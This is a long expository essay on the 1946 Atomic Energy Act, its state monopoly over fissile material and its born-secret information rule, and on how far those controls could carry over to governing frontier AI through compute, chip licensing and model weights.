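# The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and the State Nuclear Monopoly as a Model for AI

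## How the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 came about and what it set up

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act after the Connecticut senator who sponsored it, was the first United States law on nuclear energy. President Harry S. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and made it the owner of all the material in the country that could fuel a bomb and of nearly every plant that could make it. The Act also abolished patents on atomic weapons and kept atomic information secret until the AEC chose to release it. Universities and private companies did much of the work under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced most of the law and let private firms into the field under license.

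James R. Newman, who helped draft the 1946 Act, described atomic energy under it as an "island of socialism in the midst of a free-enterprise economy". The Act is being discussed again because of this state control. A few private companies now build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some people who think its dangers are comparable to the bomb's want the state to control it in a similar way. How well the Act's controls would work for AI depends a good deal on the physical differences between uranium and software.

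### Uranium, plutonium and model weights

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered it just before Christmas 1938, when they found that uranium nuclei bombarded with neutrons broke into two roughly equal pieces. The pieces weighed less than the original nucleus because the missing mass had turned into energy. Each split also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's short official history, that a chain reaction produces heat and power if controlled and an explosion if unchecked.

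Most uranium is of little use for a bomb. The form that matters, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 percent of the natural metal, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically identical. Because chemical processes cannot separate the two, engineers rely on the small difference in weight, repeating the same step many times to produce enriched uranium, which has a higher share of uranium-235. In 1940 a single laboratory instrument would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram, which helps explain why enrichment plants are so large and expensive.

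A reactor, which the wartime scientists called a pile, keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate. Inside it, some neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium, an element that the chemist Glenn Seaborg identified in early 1941 and that fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. The same type of machine can make both electricity and bomb material, so a law about the bomb could hardly exclude power stations.

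A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The computer starts with arbitrary weights, predicts the next word in a passage of text, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages reward the model for good answers and for finishing tasks. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers guard the file closely, while others release an open-weight model by publishing the file for anyone to download.

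Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. A frontier training run uses many thousands of specialized chips in data centers for weeks or months. Compute is the part of AI that most resembles an enrichment plant, since it is bulky and expensive and its chips can be counted. The model's weights have no real nuclear counterpart, because a thief can copy the file without leaving anything missing, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the amount in the vault.

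### A state industry without a statute

In 1939 and 1940, according to Gosling, academic scientists did most American fission research in university laboratories, and private foundations paid most of the cost. The federal government first contributed in February 1940, with $6,000 for reactor experiments at Columbia University. Later that year Vannevar Bush, who organized science for President Roosevelt, blocked the publication of further articles on uranium, long before any statute on atomic secrets. By November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost between $50 million and $100 million.

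That estimate was far too low. The Army took charge in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and the effort became known as the Manhattan Project. When Truman announced the Hiroshima bombing in August 1945, he put the cost at two billion dollars. The money paid for enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, three reactors and their chemical separation works at Hanford in Washington State, and the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico that designed the bombs. About 130,000 people worked for the project at its peak. Gosling compares its plant, payroll and labor force to those of the American automobile industry. Hardly anyone outside the project had known it existed.

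When the war ended, the Army still held all this, and no statute settled who should own it in the long run, whether private companies could enter the field, or what physicists could publish. Groves stayed in command through 1946. He closed the less efficient plants, kept Hanford's reactors running and set Los Alamos to building a stockpile. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and another leader of wartime science, had advised in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most.

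### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists

The War Department had a bill ready before the public knew about the atomic bomb. Two of its lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted it for the Interim Committee, a panel that advised Truman on atomic matters, and modeled it on the Manhattan Project's structure. Their first draft provided for nine commissioners, four of them military, who would serve part-time and for indefinite terms. The President would have only limited power to remove them. A full-time administrator and a deputy would run the organization day to day, and either could be a serving officer. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on October 3, 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

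May allowed one day of hearings, October 9, and heard from Groves, Bush and others close to the War Department. Project veterans objected, including Leo Szilard, the physicist who had helped Einstein write his 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the bomb. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they called the single day a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". They also disliked the bill itself, which carried prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*). The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists complained that the commission's security rules could hide decisions that deserved criticism. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued, according to the Nuclear Museum, that the government should not back a bill that in effect passed judgment on how scientists should do research.

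Scientists were divided over the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, three of the project's most eminent physicists, all found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Opposition came mostly from the laboratories at Chicago and Oak Ridge. The opponents formed a federation with a small Washington office and one secretary, and won the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations. May gave them a second day of hearings on October 18. Meanwhile, Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan held the bill up in the Senate by a procedural maneuver, and by the end of the year Truman had dropped it.

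### McMahon's bill and the spy case

The Senate had by then handed the subject to a special committee of eleven. Brien McMahon chaired it, and its members, as listed by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), included Vandenberg and Senator Johnson, who had sponsored the Army's bill. The senators spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On December 20 McMahon introduced S. 1717, which cut the commission to five members, required them to serve full-time and barred military officers from it. He presented the choice as one between military and civilian control. This was a little unfair to his opponents, whose bill also provided for a civilian commission, but theirs allowed soldiers to hold the posts with day-to-day power and his did not.

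Groves testified against it. He thought the security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, and he objected to civilians holding the bombs. He also wanted the commissioners to be part-time, because he expected more eminent people to accept the job. Truman took the other side. In a letter to McMahon on February 1, 1946, reproduced by the Truman Library (1946), he called the subject one of "paramount importance and urgency".

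Two weeks later, on February 16, news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk in Canada, had defected, and that the Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session with Groves, the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover and the Secretary of State. Groves told the senators that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. The committee's mood changed. It renamed section 10 of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and increased the penalties. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that spring that the senators agreed on keeping the secret, although scientists had told them there was no secret to keep. They were still arguing about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

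The scientists got their way on who would run atomic energy but not on openness. Section 10 of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) allowed life imprisonment, or death if a jury recommended it, for anyone who passed on atomic data with intent to injure the United States. The May-Johnson bill, which had alarmed the scientists, set a maximum of ten years in prison. The National WWII Museum counts a relaxation of the rules on sharing knowledge among the scientists' successes, which is hard to reconcile with that section. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb that the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein began, seems more accurate. It describes a bill that at first strongly emphasized research and openness, until late changes defeated part of its purpose.

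### The compromise over the military

Vandenberg's amendment got the bill through the Senate by giving the armed forces a liaison committee with a right to information and a right to complain, but no vote. The Senate passed the bill on June 1 by voice vote, without dissent. A news agency report from the next day, preserved as *Atomic Power* in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, already used the phrase "Government monopoly".

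The House added a military representative to the commission itself. On July 19, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946), it voted 99–94 to strike out a provision for sharing information on industrial uses with other nations. The next day it passed its version of the bill by 265 votes to 79. According to TIME, the House gave up the military seat in conference with the Senate. The result on information sharing was closer to what the House wanted. The final text kept international sharing as an eventual aim but forbade any exchange on industrial uses until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective safeguards existed. Both chambers approved the conference version on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1. The AEC took over from the Army on January 1, 1947, and acquired the government's existing plants, materials and contracts.

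### The commission and its overseers

The President appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a policy disagreement was not grounds for dismissal. Commissioners could not hold any other job. The first commissioners' terms would all end two years after the Act became law, and their successors would serve staggered five-year terms. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was the first chairman. Of his four colleagues, only Robert Bacher was a nuclear physicist. The commission oversaw a general manager, also appointed by the President, and four divisions for research, production, engineering and military application. The Act required the director of the military application division to be a member of the armed forces.

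A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, whom the President also chose, met at least four times a year to advise on scientific and technical questions. The AEC also had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives on everything the committee judged to bear on military applications, from bomb design to the control of information about bombs. If the committee thought the AEC was interfering with the services' responsibilities, it could take the matter to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either could then take it to the President, whose decision was final.

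The President also had direct control over parts of the weapons program. He set the amount of fissile material to be made each year, had to approve bomb production annually, and could order the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb stresses that this last power concerned custody, or who physically held the bombs, and that the Act set no rule for their use. Under Truman the AEC kept almost the whole stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of it, so this part of civilian control depended more on presidential policy than on law.

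Congress oversaw the program through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts, and every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to it. Concentrating oversight in eighteen people suited a program whose details most members of Congress could not see, but it left the other members with little independent means of checking the committee.

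Section 1 of the Act states that the effect of atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation "will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The Act included some procedures to support such revision. The AEC had to report to Congress every January and July and could recommend new laws. When it judged a civilian use of atomic energy practical, it had to send the President a report on the likely social, economic and international effects, which he would pass to Congress. The AEC could not license that use until Congress had had the report for ninety days of session. The monopoly was therefore provisional, at least on paper, and the table below lists the instruments Congress chose to start with.

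| Instrument | What the 1946 Act provided | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The AEC owns all of it and decides who may possess it; former owners receive just compensation | 5(a) |
| Production plants | The AEC owns them all, except research facilities too small to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time | 4(c) |
| Information | Data on weapons, on making fissile material and on its use for power are Restricted Data until the AEC releases them | 10 |
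| Patents | No patents on inventions useful solely for making fissile material or weapons; the Act revokes existing ones and pays compensation | 11 |
| Contractors | Companies and universities may run AEC plants, subject to inspection and security rules | 4(c) |
| Clearances | The FBI investigates and the AEC decides before a contractor's or licensee's staff may see Restricted Data | 10(b) |
| Licenses | Required for building production equipment, trading in source material such as uranium ore, and civilian uses of atomic energy | 4(e), 5(b), 7 |

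## Government ownership of fissile material, and whether computing power could be treated the same way

Sections 4 and 5 of the 1946 Act gave the AEC its property. Section 4 covered the plants that produced fissile material, and Section 5 covered the material itself, the ore it came from and the radioactive by-products of reactors.

### Title, possession and license

Section 4 made it unlawful for anyone but the AEC to own a plant that produced fissile material. Congress defined production to include separating the material from other substances, so the ban covered a chemist extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel as well as an enrichment company. A private owner could keep a research facility if the AEC judged that the facility could not make enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". Universities could therefore keep their cyclotrons, which made only tiny amounts of plutonium.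 Outside research, anyone who wanted to build, sell or buy production equipment needed a license.

Section 5 gave the AEC title to all fissile material under United States jurisdiction, including any produced later. The transfer needed no purchase, court order or notice. If a private laboratory lawfully made a little plutonium in 1950, the AEC owned it from the start and owed the laboratory just compensation, the payment the Constitution requires when the government takes private property. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became unlawful to hold or transfer fissile material without authorization, or to import or export it. Section 5 also forbade anyone to take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad, so an American company could not avoid the law by building its plant in another country.

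The Act's definition named plutonium and enriched uranium, and the AEC could add any other material it judged capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. When it did, private owners lost title to the material and became entitled to payment. This power suited materials such as uranium-233, which reactors make from thorium and which the 1954 Act later listed by name.

The Act directed the AEC to distribute enough of this material for "widespread independent research", free or for a charge, and allowed it to supply doctors and licensed users too. The AEC could not give any applicant enough for a weapon, and it had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it for an undeclared purpose.

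The law thus separated rights that an owner ordinarily holds together. The AEC owned the plutonium in a private laboratory even if the laboratory had paid to make it. A university physicist could possess a few grams of enriched uranium for an experiment, but could not sell it and had to return it on demand. A mining company could own a truckload of uranium but needed an AEC license to deliver it to a buyer.

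The mining company had more freedom because uranium ore was source material, which Congress controlled more lightly. Lighter control made sense because the AEC needed far more uranium than it had. Ore required a license only after it had left the ground, and not in amounts the AEC considered unimportant. The AEC could require reports, but not where they would discourage prospectors. It could guarantee prices, and could requisition ore if it paid for it. On public land the government reserved the uranium for itself. If it claimed what a miner dug up, it paid for the finding and digging but not for the value of the metal in the ground.

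| Material | What it covered | Who could own it | What a private user needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile | Plutonium, enriched uranium and anything the AEC added | Only the AEC | AEC authorization, for less than a bomb's worth |
| Source | Uranium, thorium and ores rich enough in them | Private owners, subject to requisition | A license to transfer, receive or export it after mining |
| Byproduct | Other substances that reactors made radioactive | The Act claimed no general title | A supply from the AEC, which gave research and medicine priority |

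State title to fissile material lasted until 1964, when Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear fuel.

### Why the rule was enforceable

The government took almost no private property in 1946, because the Manhattan Project's fissile material and plants already belonged to the state. A competitor would have had to build plants on a similar scale, with equipment that required a license. There were no nuclear power stations yet, so few businesses had any reason to want the material.

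The AEC had a second, physical advantage. In a small enough piece of plutonium or enriched uranium, too many neutrons escape to sustain a chain reaction, so an agency can hand out small amounts without giving any recipient enough for a bomb. The strictest category used by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the AEC's successors, now starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A hundred laboratories with a few grams each would together hold less than either amount.

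Inspectors can also measure the material. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of governance systems, attributes the strength of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to physical checks such as counting the centrifuges that enrich uranium, measuring the proportions of isotopes, and detecting traces of fissile material.

### The case for compute

The best-known argument that compute could be treated like uranium comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). It compares compute with the other things an AI developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and concludes that compute is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) states the aim more directly, as "to treat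 advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It reasons that the amount of compute largely determines a model's capability, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield.

The comparison between chips and enriched uranium is slightly off, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. Chips are more like the centrifuges in an enrichment plant, because they do the processing and do not turn into the model. On that reading, the relevant part of the 1946 Act is section 4, on plants, and the closest equivalent of enriched uranium is the trained model.

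Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster of chips that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed completes 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for a single training run, in about eleven and a half days. A cluster a tenth as large takes just under four months. A small cluster can therefore finish the same run if its owner waits longer, whereas a small enough amount of plutonium can't explode however long its owner waits. For this reason, Section 4's test for research facilities, which asked how much they could produce in a reasonable time, is a better model for a legal threshold on compute than a fixed quantity would be.

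Large training runs need large data centers, which show up in satellite images and in applications for power and permits. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and cited an estimate that only about 140 data centers above roughly 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Most big data centers run ordinary business software, so the images do not show whether a site is training AI, whereas an enrichment plant has a much narrower range of uses. A government that wanted to know about training runs would need data center owners to report them, which would raise questions about customers' privacy. If developers learn to spread a run over many smaller sites, it will be even harder to detect.

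Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which, somewhat like the AEC, keep title and let approved customers use the machines. A government could regulate developers through a few such companies, much as it uses banks to police money laundering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the banking comparison does not cover developers with their own data centers, because they do not go through an intermediary. Some of the largest developers are in this group.

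*Quantifiability.* A company's compute is fairly easy to measure by counting its chips and looking up their speed, but it is harder to say what the number means. Highly enriched uranium is itself dangerous, whereas training compute only suggests what a model might be able to do. Sastry and colleagues call it a high-level proxy and warn that cheap improvements after training can change a model's abilities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends compute thresholds on the grounds that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, and a regulator needs some number to act on beforehand.

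*Concentrated supply.* Compute meets this criterion better than uranium does. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment that exporting countries jointly control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that five cloud companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute in April 2026. The difficulty is that key suppliers are outside the United States. The AEC took title to material under American jurisdiction, which in 1946 covered all the important plants. A similar law today would reach data centers in Virginia and Texas but not the factories in Taiwan.

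### What a compute monopoly would take over

In 1946 Congress could forbid private ownership of plutonium without disturbing daily life, but AI chips run web searches, translation and voice recognition. Inference, the running of trained models, takes up most of the compute; Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that it made up 90 percent of the company's AI workload. If a state agency took title to these chips, it would own the hardware behind a large part of the internet and would have to decide whose requests came first. It could instead take only the machines that train frontier models, but a company can switch its other chips from inference to training.

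*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that one of critics' main objections is that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Critics also point out that private companies do most AI development and that digital technology is hard to detect. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worth making because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. That is a fair reason to study the analogy, but it gives little support to copying section 5.

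Private ownership also makes the policy expensive. Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list of its recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that is rent, but whoever owns the machines would have a claim to compensation if the government took them.

Government-owned chips would also lose their importance quickly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. According to the same list, compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If an agency seized every AI chip in the world and bought none afterwards, and growth continued at that rate, the agency would have 38 percent of the world's compute after one year and less than 6 percent after three. To maintain its monopoly, it would have to keep seizing new chips as they left the factory or become the only buyer. The AEC had a continuing claim of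 this kind on all fissile material "hereafter produced", but it also ran the plants that produced it.

Copying a model is a separate problem because it happens after training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a finished model might run on only a few dozen chips. They point out that countries that obtained information about bomb design still had to make the fissile material, which was usually what held them back. By contrast, anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model avoids the expense of training it. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had security good enough to stop organized criminals reliably, let alone a foreign intelligence service. An agency that owned every data center would therefore still have to protect the weights, just as it would have to guard enriched uranium as well as the enrichment plant.

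### The falling compute cost of a capability

Even if nobody stole a model, the compute needed to match it would fall as developers found better training methods and better data. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. For a model that needed 10^26 operations, tripling efficiency every year would reduce the requirement by a factor of 27 after three years, to about 3.7×10^24. A sixfold improvement every year would reduce it by a factor of 216 over the same period, to about 4.6×10^23.

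An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, so a thousand of them would need more than three years for the original run, even at full theoretical speed. After three years of threefold annual improvement, they could match it in 43 days. With sixfold annual improvement, they would need between five and six days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so all three times would be longer in practice, by the same factor.

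Nothing like this happens to plutonium. Weapon designers learned to use less of it, and centrifuges made uranium enrichment cheaper, but physics sets a minimum quantity for a bomb. Someone with 20 grams of plutonium in 1947 could not have expected it to be enough for a bomb by 1950.

The rate at which AI efficiency improves is uncertain. The figure of three times a year comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study of 231 language models, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses it among its estimates. The Epoch study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate implies an improvement of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three.

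The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto one scale. It assumes that a model's capability equals *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* represents the quality of its software. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with a single recipe, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant as *b* rises, ln *F* has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, each year, and *e*^1.77 is roughly 6. The result depends heavily on *k*. Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

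Some estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute that worries about AI catastrophe, tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability and measures how quickly that amount falls. The weighted average is a factor of about 60 a year, and the median is 16. There are often only a handful of models at each level, so a single unusual release can change the measured rate a great deal. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, reviews the estimates and gives its author's personal best guess of about 10. The author says this guess might change with the day, and reports a criticism that one of their earlier estimates could be up to nine times too high.

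| Estimate | Improvement per year | Stated range | Compute after three years for a capability that takes 10^26 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (after a data update) | 3.7×10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6×10^23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | not given here | 4.6×10^20 |

A small group may not be able to match these rates. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained old and new kinds of model at various sizes and found that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. An earlier estimate put a decade's progress at a factor of 22,000, but they found that for runs of about 10^16 operations the gain could be as little as a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. Most of the measured progress came from the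 move to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. These experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and the results for large runs are extrapolations. If the pattern holds, though, a group with very little compute gains less than the headline rates suggest, and past progress may owe more to a few big steps than to steady improvement.

Some of the improvement also depends on access to a stronger model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's outputs. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. A government that controlled access to the strongest models could slow improvement through distillation, but it would need rules about who may use a model and how much. The 1946 Act's provisions on material do not include such rules.

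Controlling compute would therefore delay others, as Sastry and colleagues also conclude. If the government could hold everyone outside a state program to one percent of the compute used at the frontier, the outsiders would match a given frontier model after ln 100/ln *g* years. That is a little over four years at a threefold annual rate, about two and a half at a sixfold rate and two at a tenfold rate. Bush and Conant expected an atomic lead of roughly that length in 1944. But here the limit would have to tighten every year to keep the same capability out of reach.

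Existing threshold proposals mostly go the other way. Belfield expects the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier systems and the burden on the industry stays small. A threshold meant to contain a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would have to fall. On Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took 2×10^25 operations. At a threefold rate, the three-year-old capability in the example above would need less than a fifth of that, and many more companies could afford it. A law could use one threshold to track the frontier and another to track a specific danger, but it would have to justify the second by testing models, because compute alone would no longer identify the dangerous ones.

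### Licensing chips like ore

The Act's rules for source material fit chips better than its rules for plutonium do. A uranium company owned its product, needed a license to transfer it, and had to report its holdings if the AEC asked, but small amounts were exempt. Under a similar law for chips, data center owners would keep their property, gaming cards would be exempt, and the government would track larger shipments from factory to customer.

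Several recent proposals come close to this, and none requires the state to own chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends chip registries, records of everyone who has held the chips, and ways to verify where they are, and presents these as counterparts to nuclear material accounting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registries, inspections and the monitoring of power use highly as ways to check compliance with a treaty. Belfield would make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. Companies would first notify the government of big training runs, and later submit risk assessments and perhaps seek approval.

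American export controls already apply part of this idea. In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted the equipment for making them. It updated the rules a year later and has changed them again since. When Sastry and colleagues described the rules in early 2024, they exempted consumer devices, much as the AEC exempted unimportant quantities of ore. Sastry and colleagues also reported serious doubts about enforcement and a risk that the controls would push China to build its own supply chain faster, and noted that Huawei phones already contained an advanced Chinese-made chip. AI chips are also harder to detect at the border than uranium. A radiation detector at a port can pick up nuclear material, but AI chips emit nothing that distinguishes them from other electronics.

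## The born-secret rule for atomic information

Owning the plants and the plutonium gave the AEC little control over what people knew. A physicist could work out on paper how to make fissile material without having any, and sections 4 and 5 did not stop her from publishing the result. Section 10 of the 1946 Act covered this gap by creating a legal category called Restricted Data. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only federal statutes that set up a program to restrict the spread of information, though a 1951 law on secret patent applications comes close.

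### All data in three fields

The U.S. Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material, or on using that material to generate power. The second category included enrichment plants and the reactors and chemical works that made plutonium. Because of the third, the rule covered the design of civilian power stations as well as bombs. The definition excluded anything the AEC decided "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

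The definition covered information regardless of who produced it, where, or with whose money. It applied to a professor's private calculation as well as a Los Alamos report and, read literally, it would apply to the output of an AI model. Congress also made no exception for facts that had already been published.

The AEC could remove information from the Restricted Data category but could not simply add to it. Senator McMahon offered this as a safeguard, explaining that the agency's power could only reduce the scope of the crime (quoted by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein in *Restricted Data*, 2021). The safeguard was a little weaker than he suggested, because Section 5 let the AEC designate new fissile materials, and data on producing them then became Restricted Data.

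Most ordinary government secrets rest on executive orders, which each president can rewrite. Under these orders, information becomes secret only when an authorized official examines it, decides that it meets the order's standard and classifies it. President Carter's 1978 order set the standard at a reasonable expectation of damage to national security. It also barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no government secrets unless the government acquired a property interest in it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Restricted Data needs neither an official's decision nor government ownership. If a physicist wrote a page on uranium enrichment in a field the AEC had not released, it was Restricted Data as soon as she wrote it, even if no official ever saw it.

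### How the definition became "born secret"

The Act does not use the phrase "born secret" or describe Restricted Data as classified. McMahon's first draft let anyone publish basic scientific results but allowed the AEC to restrict the techniques for achieving them under the existing Espionage Act. His committee found it hard to separate results from techniques. In April 1946, after the Canadian spy arrests, it dropped the distinction and wrote the definition of Restricted Data instead.

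The Manhattan Project had kept everything in these fields secret, and the AEC inherited hundreds of thousands of documents that nobody had reviewed for release. The sweeping wording was useful because it kept them all secret until someone had reviewed them. It is much less clear that Congress also meant the rule to cover a person who worked alone and had never seen a government file.

The AEC's lawyers noticed the problem in the summer of 1947 and asked the Justice Department about it. The Attorney General replied that there was "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover all atomic development, with or without government sponsorship. He admitted that this reading had difficulties and suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding the words "whatever the source or origin". The AEC passed his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which took no action.

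The phrase "born secret" came into use at the Joint Committee's hearings in 1953, when companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. The AEC's director of classification testified that information on power reactors was "'born' classified". Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a New York lawyers' committee, called all atomic data "born secret" and proposed making it "born free", with exceptions for weapons and for anything the AEC could show to be dangerous. Congress kept the definition in the 1954 Act with small changes, including an explicit mention of weapon design. Wellerstein concludes that the drafters of 1946 do not seem to have foreseen the born-secret reading, which developed as officials read the words "all data" very literally.

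### Penalties and the free exchange of ideas

Creating Restricted Data was not a crime, and passing it on was a crime only if the person intended harm or had reason to expect it.

| Offense in the 1946 Act | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing or acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it; otherwise 20 years and $20,000 |
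| Disclosing or acquiring Restricted Data | Intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | 20 years and $20,000 |
| Disclosing Restricted Data | Reason to believe it will be used in either way | 10 years and $10,000 |
| Removing, altering or destroying documents or equipment used in federally supported atomic work | Either intent | As for disclosure with that intent |

The Attorney General had to approve every prosecution under section 10. Congress abolished the death penalty for these offenses in 1969.

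The ten-year offense was the one that worried scientists. The foreign nation did not have to be an enemy, and anyone who publishes in a journal knows that foreigners will read it. An American who published a useful result on reactors might therefore have had "reason to believe" that it would help Britain or France.

Yet the same section directed the AEC to permit and encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science depends on. Under Section 3, AEC research contracts could not restrict publication more than the law did. The Senate committee that wrote the bill had doubted the value of secrecy. In its report, the committee described atomic secrets as largely "secrets of nature" and warned that the protection they gave "grows weaker day by day".

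Congress put security first in the Act's text, and the AEC did so in practice. In August 1948, under pressure from scientists, the agency lifted its restrictions on mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology. It kept them on the fission process and on elements above atomic number 90, including uranium and plutonium, so open work on reactors remained impossible. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told the Joint Committee in 1957 that outsiders did not dare publish anything "except what they know to be stale". V. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, testified that under the rule only a favored few could have new ideas about reactors.

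The AEC's general manager, K. E. Fields, answered these complaints in 1956. He explained that once the agency released a field, later discoveries in that field were unrestricted from the start. He also warned against replacing the rule with ordinary classification, because the Defense Department could then decide which reactor technology had military uses and keep it secret. The rule left most of those decisions with a civilian agency. His argument about who should hold the power was reasonable, but it did not help a researcher who could not find out which fields were open.

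### Private centrifuges and laser fusion

For about its first decade, the AEC did not have to decide whether a private person could create Restricted Data, because the few companies with access were its own contractors, bound by contract to its security rules. In 1960, several American companies began to explore the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it. The AEC worried that the process might make bomb material cheaply in plants small enough to hide.

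The AEC's staff proposed to give companies access to government centrifuge data if they took out a permit, which would require them to accept security controls and share their results. A company that did not want the data would need no permit and would escape the controls. The AEC closed this loophole in April 1961 by applying the terms "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". It did not openly explain that the change rested on the idea that private research could produce government secrets.

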